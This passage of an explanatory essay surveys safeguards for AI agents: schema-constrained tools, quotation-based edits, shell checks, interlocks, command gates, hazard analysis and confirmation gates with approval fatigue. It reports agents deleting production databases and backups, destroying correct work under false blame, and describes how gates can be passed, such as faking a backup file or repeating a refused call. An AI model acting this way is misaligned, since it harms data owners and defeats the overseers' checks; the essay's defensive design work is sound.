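| Instructions to write out a thought first | 59 |
| The model's official prompt format | 22 |
| Official prompt format with strict mode | 0 |

A fuller description made almost no difference, and asking the model to reason first made matters much worse. Strict mode nearly guaranteed the drop to zero, because the model had only one tool and could not write any other name. The rise in valid tool runs from 73 to 97 and in solved problems from 44 to 61 is more informative, because it shows that the model usually did something useful once it could not write a wrong name. The experiment covers one tool and one small model, and an agent with fifty tools could still pick the wrong one from the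 permitted list.

In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared three ways of describing tools to an agent: ordinary prose documentation, schemas, and schemas plus detailed error messages that identified the faulty field. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same source so that both contained the same information. The agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They scored 276 runs after excluding 12 that timed out.

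| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's format | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Well-formed calls that did not help with the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

With schemas, the agent made 1.67 fewer malformed calls per run but 2.10 more well-formed calls that were useless or inappropriate. It solved no tasks under any condition. The schemas seem to have corrected the format of many calls without making them useful. The error messages did not help, although Anthropic's 2025 guide recommends messages that explain how to correct a call. The model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, was tiny, and a larger one might have made better use of the messages. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a schema only by how many format errors it removes.

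Software that enforces a strict format can also discard good calls. In their main experiments, Wang and Sang used a Qwen coding model whose tool calls did not match the format that the surrounding software expected. The model scored 0.00 on simple function-calling tasks, and because no error appeared, it seemed not to have acted at all. When they replaced the software that translated between the two formats, the same model scored 0.96. A tool that rejects a call should therefore return an error that the agent and the engineer can see.

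### Edits located by quoted text

When a coding agent edits a file, it has to specify where the change belongs. One way is by line number, as in "replace lines 40 to 52". If another edit has added a line above line 40 since the agent last read the file, every later line has moved down by one, so the tool overwrites the wrong lines and reports success.

The alternative is for the agent to quote the text it wants to replace. The tool searches the file for the quotation and replaces it with the new text, even if the quoted text has moved. If that text has changed or disappeared, the tool returns an error and leaves the file untouched. The quotation works rather like the shape of a connector, since the edit can be made only where the text matches. Claude Code and Pi both edit files this way.

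In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested 640 edits to 224 Python files. He defined the correct result of each edit in advance, then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying it. He could then distinguish clean failures, in which the tool refuses the edit and the agent can try again, from silent failures, in which the tool changes the wrong text without reporting it.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct edits in altered files | Silent failures |
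|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A one-line shift caused line-number edits to corrupt 99.1% of files. This figure does not measure how often shifts occur in real sessions. Schluntz and Zhang had already advised against formats that require a model to keep count of lines, but their reason was that such formats are hard for models to write.

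Exact quotation is safe but often rejects edits that a person would find obvious, for example after someone has reindented the code. Approximate matching handles most of these edits, but its silent failure rate rose to 39% when one edit changed several separate passages, because the tool had less text to match for each passage. Edits that identified a function by name also hit the wrong one 12.7% of the time in unaltered files, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

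The tool also needs a rule for quotations that appear twice. When it changed the first match instead of refusing, even exact quotation produced silent failures in 2.0% of trials. Althoubi built a stricter tool that required a long enough quotation and one match that was clearly better than the others. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for approximate matching. Refusals slow the agent down because it has to read the file again and write a new edit. For unattended work, the delay is usually worthwhile because nobody is there to notice a corrupted file.

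### Checking the form of shell commands

Engineers cannot give every operation its own narrow tool. Many agents work through a shell, which accepts commands for hundreds of programs, and much of their usefulness comes from that freedom. A harness can still check the form of each command before running it.

Althoubi's second experiment tested three such checks on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The first uses the shell to check the command's syntax. The second checks that the program exists on the computer. The third looks up each option, such as the `-n` in `grep -n`, in the program's help text. One-fifth of the commands came from a collection of working examples. He made the others invalid, with equal numbers of malformed commands, nonexistent programs, invalid long options and invalid short options.

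Together the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and blocked 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 of these false alarms came from the third check, which rejected real options that it failed to find in the help text. The first two checks raised no false alarms but caught only half of the invalid commands. When Althoubi set the third check to ignore one especially ambiguous kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the checks still caught the same share of invalid commands. The checks usually take about 2.5 milliseconds and need no second model.

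Whether a 10% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often agents write invalid commands. Four-fifths of the commands in the test were invalid, which is surely far above the rate in ordinary work. If an agent wrote 1,000 commands and 10 were invalid, the full set of checks would catch nine or ten of them but also block about 99 good commands, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Althoubi tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid, so the study does not establish how common such errors are.

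He recommends that the harness block a command that fails on syntax or names a missing program, but only warn the agent about an unfamiliar option. This applies the factory distinction between shutdown and warning devices, and reserves blocking for cases in which the check is almost certainly right.

### A well-formed call with the wrong value

All of these devices check whether a request has an acceptable form. Althoubi states that a valid command with a harmful effect will pass, and so will an edit that puts faulty code in the right place. In the test-order example, a syntax check alone would not have caught the original slip, because a command that deletes all of September's orders is valid database code.

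The narrower `delete_test_orders` tool stops that command, but the agent could still send this call:

`{"database": "live", "month": "2026-08"}`

Both values are on the permitted lists, so if the employee asked for September, the tool still deletes August's test records and reports success. The agent could also choose `live` when it meant to rehearse on the copy.

Spinal connectors have the same weakness. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* describes a drug mistakenly injected into a patient's spinal fluid. It recommends the new connectors but cautions that they may not help when a clinician picks up the wrong vial. A syringe with the correct connector will still fit if it contains the wrong drug.

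Constrained decoding can turn a detectable error into an undetectable one. Suppose the employee wants records removed from an archive database, which is not on the tool's list. Without strict mode, the model might write `archive`, and the harness would reject the call. Strict mode prevents the model from writing `archive`, so if it calls the tool, it has to choose `copy` or `live`. A designer can reduce this risk by adding a value such as `other`, which makes the tool stop and request clarification.

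Another partial remedy is to ask for the same information twice. The tool could require both a numeric month, such as `2026-08`, and the month's name, and refuse the call if they disagree. That would catch many slips, because an agent that means September but miscopies one of the values will enter two different months. An agent that mistakenly believes the employee wants August would still get through, because it will enter August in both places.

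The narrow tool prevents the mistake described earlier, in which the agent decides that every order with a total of zero is a test, because the tool deletes only rows that the testers have already marked. But if the agent also has a tool for editing orders, it can mark the customers' voucher orders as tests and then delete them, and both calls are well-formed.

The form of the call also cannot show whether the agent has followed the company's rules on backup and approval, because the agent sends the same two values either way.

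## Interlocks that check the state of the system before an action runs

To enforce its rules on backup and approval, the company needs to check the state of the system, not just the wording of the call. An interlock does this by letting action *a* run only if condition *C* holds at that moment. If *C* is false, the interlock blocks the action even when the agent has filled in the request correctly.

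An interlock's condition has to hold at the moment of the action. A microwave oven heats only while its door is closed, so having closed the door a minute earlier isn't enough. Similarly, a backup made this morning doesn't help if someone deleted it at noon.

Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* describes interlocks alongside two other forcing functions, lock-ins and lockouts. A lock-in keeps an operation going until it is safe to stop, as when a word processor keeps a document open until the user decides whether to save it. A lockout keeps people away from a danger. For example, a gate on a staircase stops people fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. Interlocks suit actions that are right at some times and wrong at others, because they allow the action as soon as the required condition is true.

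### The Therac-25 and interlocks that share a fault

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a far stronger beam, which was safe only when a turntable had moved the right equipment into its path. An interlock can enforce this condition by blocking the strong beam unless the turntable is in the X-ray position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical parts enforced such conditions. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of these hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

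In two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed the slip and corrected it within seconds, too quickly for the software to fully register the change. The software set the turntable for electrons but left the beam at X-ray strength. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences.

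The repairs included a circuit that measures the radiation directly and stops the beam after a single pulse if the level is unsafe. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against many hardware failures and software errors. The circuit responds to the dose, so nobody has to predict which fault will cause an overdose.

AECL also had people inspect the code. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that they found no faulty path through the functions that controlled scanning and beam energy, but the code was too complex and the time too short for them to be confident in it. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Three decades later, Leveson warned in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

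An agent's interlocks are usually software, like the rest of the harness, but they can still be independent of the agent in two ways. First, an interlock should get its facts from a source other than the model. For example, the harness should query the backup service to confirm that a backup exists, and ignore the agent's statement that it made one. Second, the agent should not be able to change the interlock or the records it reads. If the harness only checks for a file named `backup.sql`, an agent with shell access can pass the check by creating an empty file.

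### The arithmetic of two safeguards

A company might add a second safeguard in case the interlock fails. Suppose that the interlock has a miss rate of *p* and the second safeguard a miss rate of *q*. The chance that both miss the same dangerous action is:

P(both miss) = *p* × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The probability that both fail equals *p* × *q* only if the two fail independently, and two copies of one model may not. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the figures for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if their failures coincide perfectly.

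Most real safeguards fall in between. Suppose the harness has an interlock that requires a backup before any deletion from the live database, and a separate limit on how many live rows an agent can delete in an hour. Each misses 5% of dangerous calls. Both read the same settings file to identify the live database, and for 2% of dangerous calls that file wrongly labels the live database as a copy.

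| Out of 10,000 dangerous calls | If failures are independent | With the shared settings file |
|---|---|---|
| The interlock misses | 500 | 500 |
| The limit misses | 500 | 500 |
| Both miss because the file is wrong | 0 | 200 |
| Both miss by coincidence | 25 | 9 |
| Both miss in total | 25 | 209 |

In the last column, both safeguards miss the same 200 dangerous calls because of the file, and each misses 300 of the other 9,800 for reasons of its own. Those separate failures overlap on about nine calls (300 × 300 ÷ 9,800). The pair therefore misses about 209 dangerous calls, over eight times as many as it would if all the failures were independent, although each safeguard alone misses no more than before.

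Fixing either safeguard's own faults could prevent only those nine cases. To prevent the other 200, an engineer has to remove the shared cause, for example by having the limit identify the live database from the server's address. The PocketOS accident, in which an agent deleted a production database and its backups together, shows the same problem in storage. A backup may satisfy an interlock but fail to protect the data if the same command can delete both.

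### A hospital alert that delayed treatment

False alarms are more disruptive with an interlock than with a warning, because the work stops. Strom and colleagues (2010) measured the benefit and the harm of a near-interlock in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Together they can cause dangerous bleeding, so the hospital's ordering system almost completely blocked clinicians from prescribing one to a patient already taking the other.

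The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive the alert or to a control group. Clinicians who received the alert did not place the order again within ten minutes in 57% of cases, compared with about 14% in the control group. The alert worked by that measure, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

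The alert checked whether the patient was on both drugs, which is only a rough guide to whether the prescription is wrong. Some patients need both, and a doctor can manage the risk by adjusting the dose and testing the blood more often. Prescriptions for those patients failed the check even though they were correct.

Before adding an interlock, an engineer should estimate how much harm a wrongful refusal could do. If an interlock wrongly stops an agent from deleting test records, the records stay in the database for another day and nobody suffers. But an interlock that prevents an agent from restarting a failed server until a backup finishes could prolong an outage. Some systems need an override for such cases, although an agent may misuse it.

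### Three interlocks for agents

The harness can check many useful conditions without understanding the agent's plan. Three of them protect against common ways of losing work.

| Action | Condition | How the harness checks it | What it does not catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The agent has read the current version | It compares the file with a fingerprint stored at the last reading | The agent misunderstood what it read |
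| Delete database rows | A recent backup contains them | It looks them up through the backup service | The backup is damaged and will not restore |
| Reset a project to an earlier version | There are no unsaved changes | It asks the version control system for a list of changed files | The reset also drops saved changes that someone needs |

The first interlock can fail when the harness compacts the context. The harness may still have a record that the agent read the file, but the summary may have dropped the file's text. If the harness clears these records after each compaction, the agent has to read the file again before editing it.

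The third is close to Norman's lock-in, because it protects unfinished work from an abrupt end. It also shows why a refusal should explain how to meet the condition, as in "Save or set aside the changes in these three files first." An agent that sees only "Reset refused" may look for another way to reset the project.

The engineer can put the interlock inside the `delete_test_orders` tool. In the pseudocode below, "refuse" means the tool deletes nothing, unlocks the table and returns the message.

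```
on delete_test_orders(database, month):
    lock the orders table in database
    rows = test orders created in month

    if database is "live":
        backup = newest completed backup listed by the backup service

        if there is no backup, or it is over 1 hour old:
            refuse "Back up the orders table first."

        if any of rows is missing from backup or differs from its copy:
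            refuse "The backup does not cover these rows."

        if the approval register has no entry for (live, month):
            refuse "The owner has not approved this month."

    delete rows
    unlock the table

if any check fails to finish:
    refuse "Could not confirm that deletion is safe."
```

The lock prevents other programs from changing a row after the tool has compared it with the backup but before the deletion is complete. The final rule covers failures of the interlock itself. If the backup service does not respond, the tool does not run the deletion, just as the welding machine in the General Motors factory stays idle when no current flows.

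This interlock stops an agent from forgetting the backup (a lapse) or going ahead without the owner's reply (a violation). It also catches the wrong-month error that passed the schema check. If the agent enters August, the tool rejects the call because the register holds an approval only for September. The owner can still approve the wrong month, and the register cannot show whether they read the request before agreeing.

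The agent that relabels customers' voucher orders as tests can still delete them if the owner has approved the month. The interlock at least ensures that a backup contains those orders.

### Gates with no language model in them

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, turn this arrangement into a general design that they call a command gate. It works in three steps:

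1. The model proposes an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters.
2. A policy checker that contains no language model looks at the action, the parameters and the context, such as who the user is and how sensitive the data are. It returns "allow" or "deny".
3. If the answer is "allow", trusted software builds the real command and runs it.

The checker is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same answer, and an agent cannot get an exception by arguing for one. The context can also include what the agent has read. One example policy prevents an agent that has just read untrusted text from opening confidential files until the user confirms the step.

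Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no output from the model can cause a denied action to run, provided that the checker is correct and every action passes through it. This guarantee doesn't hold if the agent has a second route to the database that bypasses the checker, or if the checker accepts an empty backup file. Engineers can use the theorem to decide where to concentrate their effort, but it doesn't show that a particular gate is safe.

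The paper acknowledges that good policies are hard to write and that an action the policy allows can still do harm. It reports no measurements but proposes targets for future tests, including wrongful refusals below 5%, a loss of less than 10% in task success and a typical delay under 50 milliseconds. If the 5% limit applies to individual calls, an agent could make 200 harmless calls in a task, have nine of them refused, and still meet the target.

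### Finding the conditions through hazard analysis

An interlock enforces only the condition its designers specified, even if it is built without errors. Leveson and Turner wrote that most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as an omission or a system state that the designers did not handle properly. They considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual because coding errors played a part in them.

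Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such gaps before an accident. Engineers use it in aviation and for autonomous vehicles. It concentrates on how the parts of a system interact, because harm can occur even when every part works as designed. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted it to agents:

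1. List the people whom the agent affects, including those who never use it.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss.
3. Work out which actions by the agent could cause each loss.
4. Decide which losses are serious enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.
5. Translate each requirement into a rule that software can enforce on tool calls.

One example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people involved. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools both work correctly.

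The analysis produces two requirements. To protect the user's privacy, the agent must not send an email containing information that is private from its recipient. To keep colleagues promptly informed, it must email each attendee immediately after every change to an event. The second rule requires an action instead of restricting one, but a harness could enforce it with an interlock that blocks all other calls until the agent has sent the emails.

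The same steps produce several conditions for the deletion of test orders:

| Who is affected | Possible loss | How the agent could cause it | Condition for the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Their orders disappear | It deletes rows that are not tests | Every selected row has the test mark |
| Testers | They lose records they still need | It deletes the wrong month | The approval names the same month |
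| The database's owner | Nobody can undo an error | It deletes rows before a usable backup exists | A recent backup contains every row |
| Accountants | A monthly report has missing figures | It deletes rows while the report is running | No report is reading the table |

The tool already includes the first three conditions. The fourth is new and can't be derived from the company's two written rules, which cover only backup and the owner's approval. An engineer is more likely to find it by starting from what the accountants could lose.

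Doshi and colleagues propose interlocks for only some tool calls. They sort calls into those that the harness always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those that need the user's confirmation. To test this approach, they built a formal model of the calendar agent and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

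This shows that the rules are consistent with one another and still allow the agent to function, but not that they would work in a running product, where someone has to label every piece of data correctly as private or public. Doshi and colleagues also limit their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because the possible losses are hard to list for an agent that can do almost anything.

### Conditions that depend on a conversation

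Some conditions that an interlock must check are not recorded in any database. For example, an airline might let its agent cancel a booking only after the customer has explicitly agreed, which could happen anywhere in the conversation and in any wording. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, a gate that uses code to check facts in the records and a second model to check facts in the conversation.

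Before the agent starts work, a language model translates the company's policy into code, a set of yes-or-no questions, and a rule for combining the answers. For example, an airline's policy permits a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the reason. When the agent proposes a call that would change a record, the code checks dates, amounts and similar facts. A model called Kev estimates the probability that the answer to each question is "yes", and the interlock treats the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less. If the call fails the check, the harness discards it and tells the agent what was wrong.

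The researchers tested parts of the gate separately on 50 simulated airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. A task counted as solved only if the database ended in the right state and the agent had given the customer the required information.

| Version of the gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Every change refused once, without a check | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
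| Code and questions | 72% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary code. When the questions were added to the code, the agent solved only two more tasks, which could be chance in a single run. The version that refused every change once shows that GPT-4.1 did not improve merely by getting a second try. However, in a separate comparison over three runs, an automatic second look helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did.

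On the airline tasks, the gate increased the share of tasks solved in all three runs for four of six agents and reduced it for two. On telephone support tasks, JevAct also stopped agents from giving up before they had tried the required repairs, a constraint that Norman calls a lock-in. The share of these tasks solved every time rose for all eight agents, by an average of 17 percentage points. However, the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend on how the customer behaves.

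After two refusals, JevAct lets the agent's next proposal run unchecked, so it is not a strict interlock. This rule keeps the gate from blocking the agent indefinitely, which may be sensible for a booking system where wrongful refusals annoy customers. But an agent that repeats a forbidden deletion would succeed on the third attempt.

The gate also misses errors that the policy does not cover. For example, a call can comply with every airline rule and still book the wrong flight. In a sample of 260 proposed changes, 101 were incorrect, and 42 of those broke none of the rules that the questions check. Even if Kev had answered every question perfectly, the gate would have missed about 42% of the incorrect calls.

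The designers' effort to reduce false alarms may cause more misses. During development, they dropped any question that flagged more than 10% of the calls to a tool, because they thought Kev probably lacked the evidence to answer it. But they didn't check which of the flagged calls were wrong. A question could also flag many calls because agents often break the rule it tests, and dropping it would then remove one of the most useful checks.

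### A gate compared with a written rule

If interlocks work because they do not depend on the agent's attention, they should be much more effective than written instructions. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few direct comparisons. It studies what agents do when someone wrongly blames them for a fault.

In each of the 365 tasks, the agent starts with correct work, either its own or inherited from a colleague, and someone then wrongly blames that work for a problem. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting for a fault and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent can read in the files why the setting is correct, but the evidence that would settle the question is on a provider's dashboard that it cannot access. It should therefore leave the setting alone and ask for the missing evidence.

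The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of events on the system as the agent left it. For the certificate, they simulated 60 secure connections, which all succeed if the setting is intact and all fail if the agent has removed it. Among 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting after writing that no replacement certificate existed and that the removal would disable secure connections.

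They then tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses:

- **The evidence rule** is an instruction. It tells the agent to present new evidence that someone can check independently before it deletes or reverses verified work.
- **The irreversible-action gate** is in the harness. It holds destructive calls until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms a second time.
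- **The live-signal gate** works in the same way, but only after the recent conversation shows signs that the agent is accepting false blame or ignoring evidence.

| Remedy | Runs with damage | Severity of false confessions | Overall failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| Evidence rule | 13.2% | 16.3 | 12.6 |
| Irreversible-action gate | 11.9% | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Live-signal gate | 10.8% | 17.1 | 12.8 |

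The irreversible-action gate reduced the share of damaged runs by about 72%, and the written rule by about 69%. The rule did slightly better on the overall score, which also counts false confessions and failures to use evidence. Based on the hospital ranking, which puts barriers well above rules, one would have expected a larger difference in the gate's favor.

One explanation is that the rule was unusually good. It named the actions it covered and the evidence it required, and it addressed the exact failure the tasks were designed to provoke. The tasks were also short, with one to three exchanges each, so the rule had little time to lose influence or be dropped from a summary. Chen's experiments with compaction suggest that the rule would do worse in a long session, whereas a gate in the harness would remain however often the session was summarised.

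The gate was also more consistent than the rule, which the average doesn't show. Across the eight combinations of model and harness, the share of damaged runs ranged from 5.1% to 31.7% with the rule and from 5.1% to 16.7% with the gate. The gate did better in five combinations and the rule in three. With GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, almost twice as many runs were damaged with the rule as with the gate. An engineer who can't test every combination has reason to prefer the gate because its worst result was less severe.

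The gate was also weaker than a strict interlock. It opened when the agent cited evidence, so it relied partly on the agent's own account, which the backup interlock in `delete_test_orders` does not. The experiment therefore shows that a precise instruction can match a gate that relies partly on the agent's account, but not that it can match one that checks the facts independently.

Every accusation in the study was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have received a perfect score. The study never tested whether the rule or the gate would let a justified correction through, so its results don't give a false alarm rate for either one. In ordinary work, many complaints about a broken certificate are right, and a remedy that delays those repairs could repeat the problem of the hospital alert.

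The researchers did not test the rule and the irreversible-action gate together. On its own, the rule left 31% of the damage and the gate left 28%. If they failed independently, using both would leave about 9% and reduce the share of damaged runs from 41.9% to under 4%. But both accept evidence from the agent's workspace, where some tasks put a forged notice. A convincing forgery could get past both, as the faulty settings file did in the earlier example. A gate that checked the provider's dashboard directly would not have this weakness.

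## Confirmation gates and the attention of the approver

An interlock can check for a backup because the backup service records each one. But no system records whether the owner of the orders table wants September's test records deleted until somebody asks, so an interlock has nothing to check. A confirmation gate sends the owner that question and holds the action until they answer.

A familiar confirmation gate is the dialog that requires a user to confirm the deletion of 214 files. It works best against slips. Someone who meant to delete one file but selected the whole folder can see from the number that something is wrong. The dialog does much less to prevent mistakes. Someone who wrongly believes that the files are duplicates will confirm, because they intend to delete all of them.

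A confirmation gate works only if the user's answer depends on what the prompt asks. Norman's account of practised routines suggests that when a user presses Enter at every prompt, the keystroke eventually becomes the last step of deleting a file, and the user confirms the deletion before noticing which file was selected.

### Drug alerts and security warnings

Hospital ordering systems alert clinicians when a prescription may clash with an allergy, another drug or the patient's kidney function, and usually let them override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

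Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Clinicians often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. In one study, clinicians overrode drug-interaction alerts less often than drug-allergy alerts (60% compared with 77%), but reviewers approved of only 12% of the interaction overrides, compared with 92% of the allergy overrides. If the reviewed cases were typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 53% of the interaction alerts and 6% of the allergy alerts.

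False alarms also affect how people treat true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the ones that matter. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* cites a study of two large medical centres where clinicians overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Hospitals call this habit alert fatigue. The equivalent for agents is **approval fatigue**, in which people who answer many prompts start to approve them without reading them.

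Experiments on computer security warnings show the loss of attention more directly. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested dialogs designed to be harder to ignore. In one experiment, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, cite this result and a follow-up in which more frequent exposure cut the share who noticed to about a third.

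In a later, longer study, Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a three-week field experiment, phone users heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed apps. The decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance kept changing, for example with a red background or a jiggling animation. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that people heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time.

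In an online experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification also paid less attention to a security warning they saw only once. The researchers attribute this to generalisation (treating the new message like the old ones) rather than tiredness. If they are right, the word "fatigue" may suggest the wrong remedy, because even a rested user can dismiss the first prompt of the day out of habit.

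### Undo for actions that can be reversed

A confirmation takes a little attention for every action, while undo takes attention only when something has gone wrong. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 files in a year, five of them by accident. At three seconds each, confirmations take 50 minutes, and the person may still confirm several of the five accidents out of habit. Restoring the five files from a recycle bin, at two minutes each, takes ten minutes. Undo also comes at a better moment, because the person can see what happened instead of having to predict it.

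This argument holds only if the effect is fully reversible, somebody notices it in time, and the same error cannot destroy the means of recovery. It fails for a sent email or a leaked password. It can work for the test orders if `delete_test_orders` moves rows to a holding table, which a scheduled job empties after 30 days, instead of deleting them. Choosing the wrong month would then take a few minutes to reverse. The agent must have no access to the holding table, or it could wipe out both copies, as the agent at PocketOS did with the database and its backups.

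Designers can then reserve confirmations for irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The gate blocks some actions, allows others without asking, and sends only the rest to a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, and recommends that tools make it clearer which actions users can reverse.

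Undo works less well when it depends on the agent to notice its own error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool that also deleted or overwrote an important file. The agent reversed changes in 66 runs. In the other 36 it reversed nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of runs ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no safeguard. YoloFS's design also includes a final review by a person, which might catch some of the harmful changes the agent missed.

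On a second set of tasks, which included leaked credentials, YoloFS did no better than having no safeguard (21.2% of runs were harmful with YoloFS and 19.7% without). Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can take back a credential once the agent has sent it.

### The agent errs, but a person has to pay attention

In the hospital, the clinician who wrote the prescription also answers the alert. With an AI agent, the agent makes the error, but a human approver answers the confirmation request, and it is the approver's attention that wears out.

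The approver therefore lacks the main advantage of someone confirming their own action, who can compare the screen with what they just decided to do. The approver knows what they asked the agent to do, but they did not choose this command and have to work out its purpose, which the prompt may not make clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. In one, the agent asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

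Agents also produce requests faster than people do, and without tiring. A gate's miss rate therefore depends partly on how many other prompts the same person has to answer, a number the gate's designer may not control.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this effect. A simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

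reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor after 65 reviews. Turan applied the model to 125 mostly difficult agent actions, with an automated guard choosing which ones to send to the reviewer. When the guard sent everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%, because the reviewer had more attention left for those. These results follow from the assumed curve and are not measurements of real reviewers. They show that if attention runs down in roughly this way, a company can make an agent less safe by asking for more approvals.

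Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A plan describes the work in prose before the agent starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Permission prompts interrupt users dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each covers a single command.

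Neither figure measures how well users spot danger. If two in every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of all commands, so a 97% approval rate could be consistent with careful review. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they think it is unsafe. Measuring how well they spot danger requires showing them commands known to be dangerous.

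### The planted command

Anthropic commissioned such a test. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in what it described as a coding study. They worked in a specially prepared environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did nothing harmful.

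The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
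|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that required approval from both a person and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than with auto mode alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six. The numbers are small, but this suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

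Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the planted command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked fastest.

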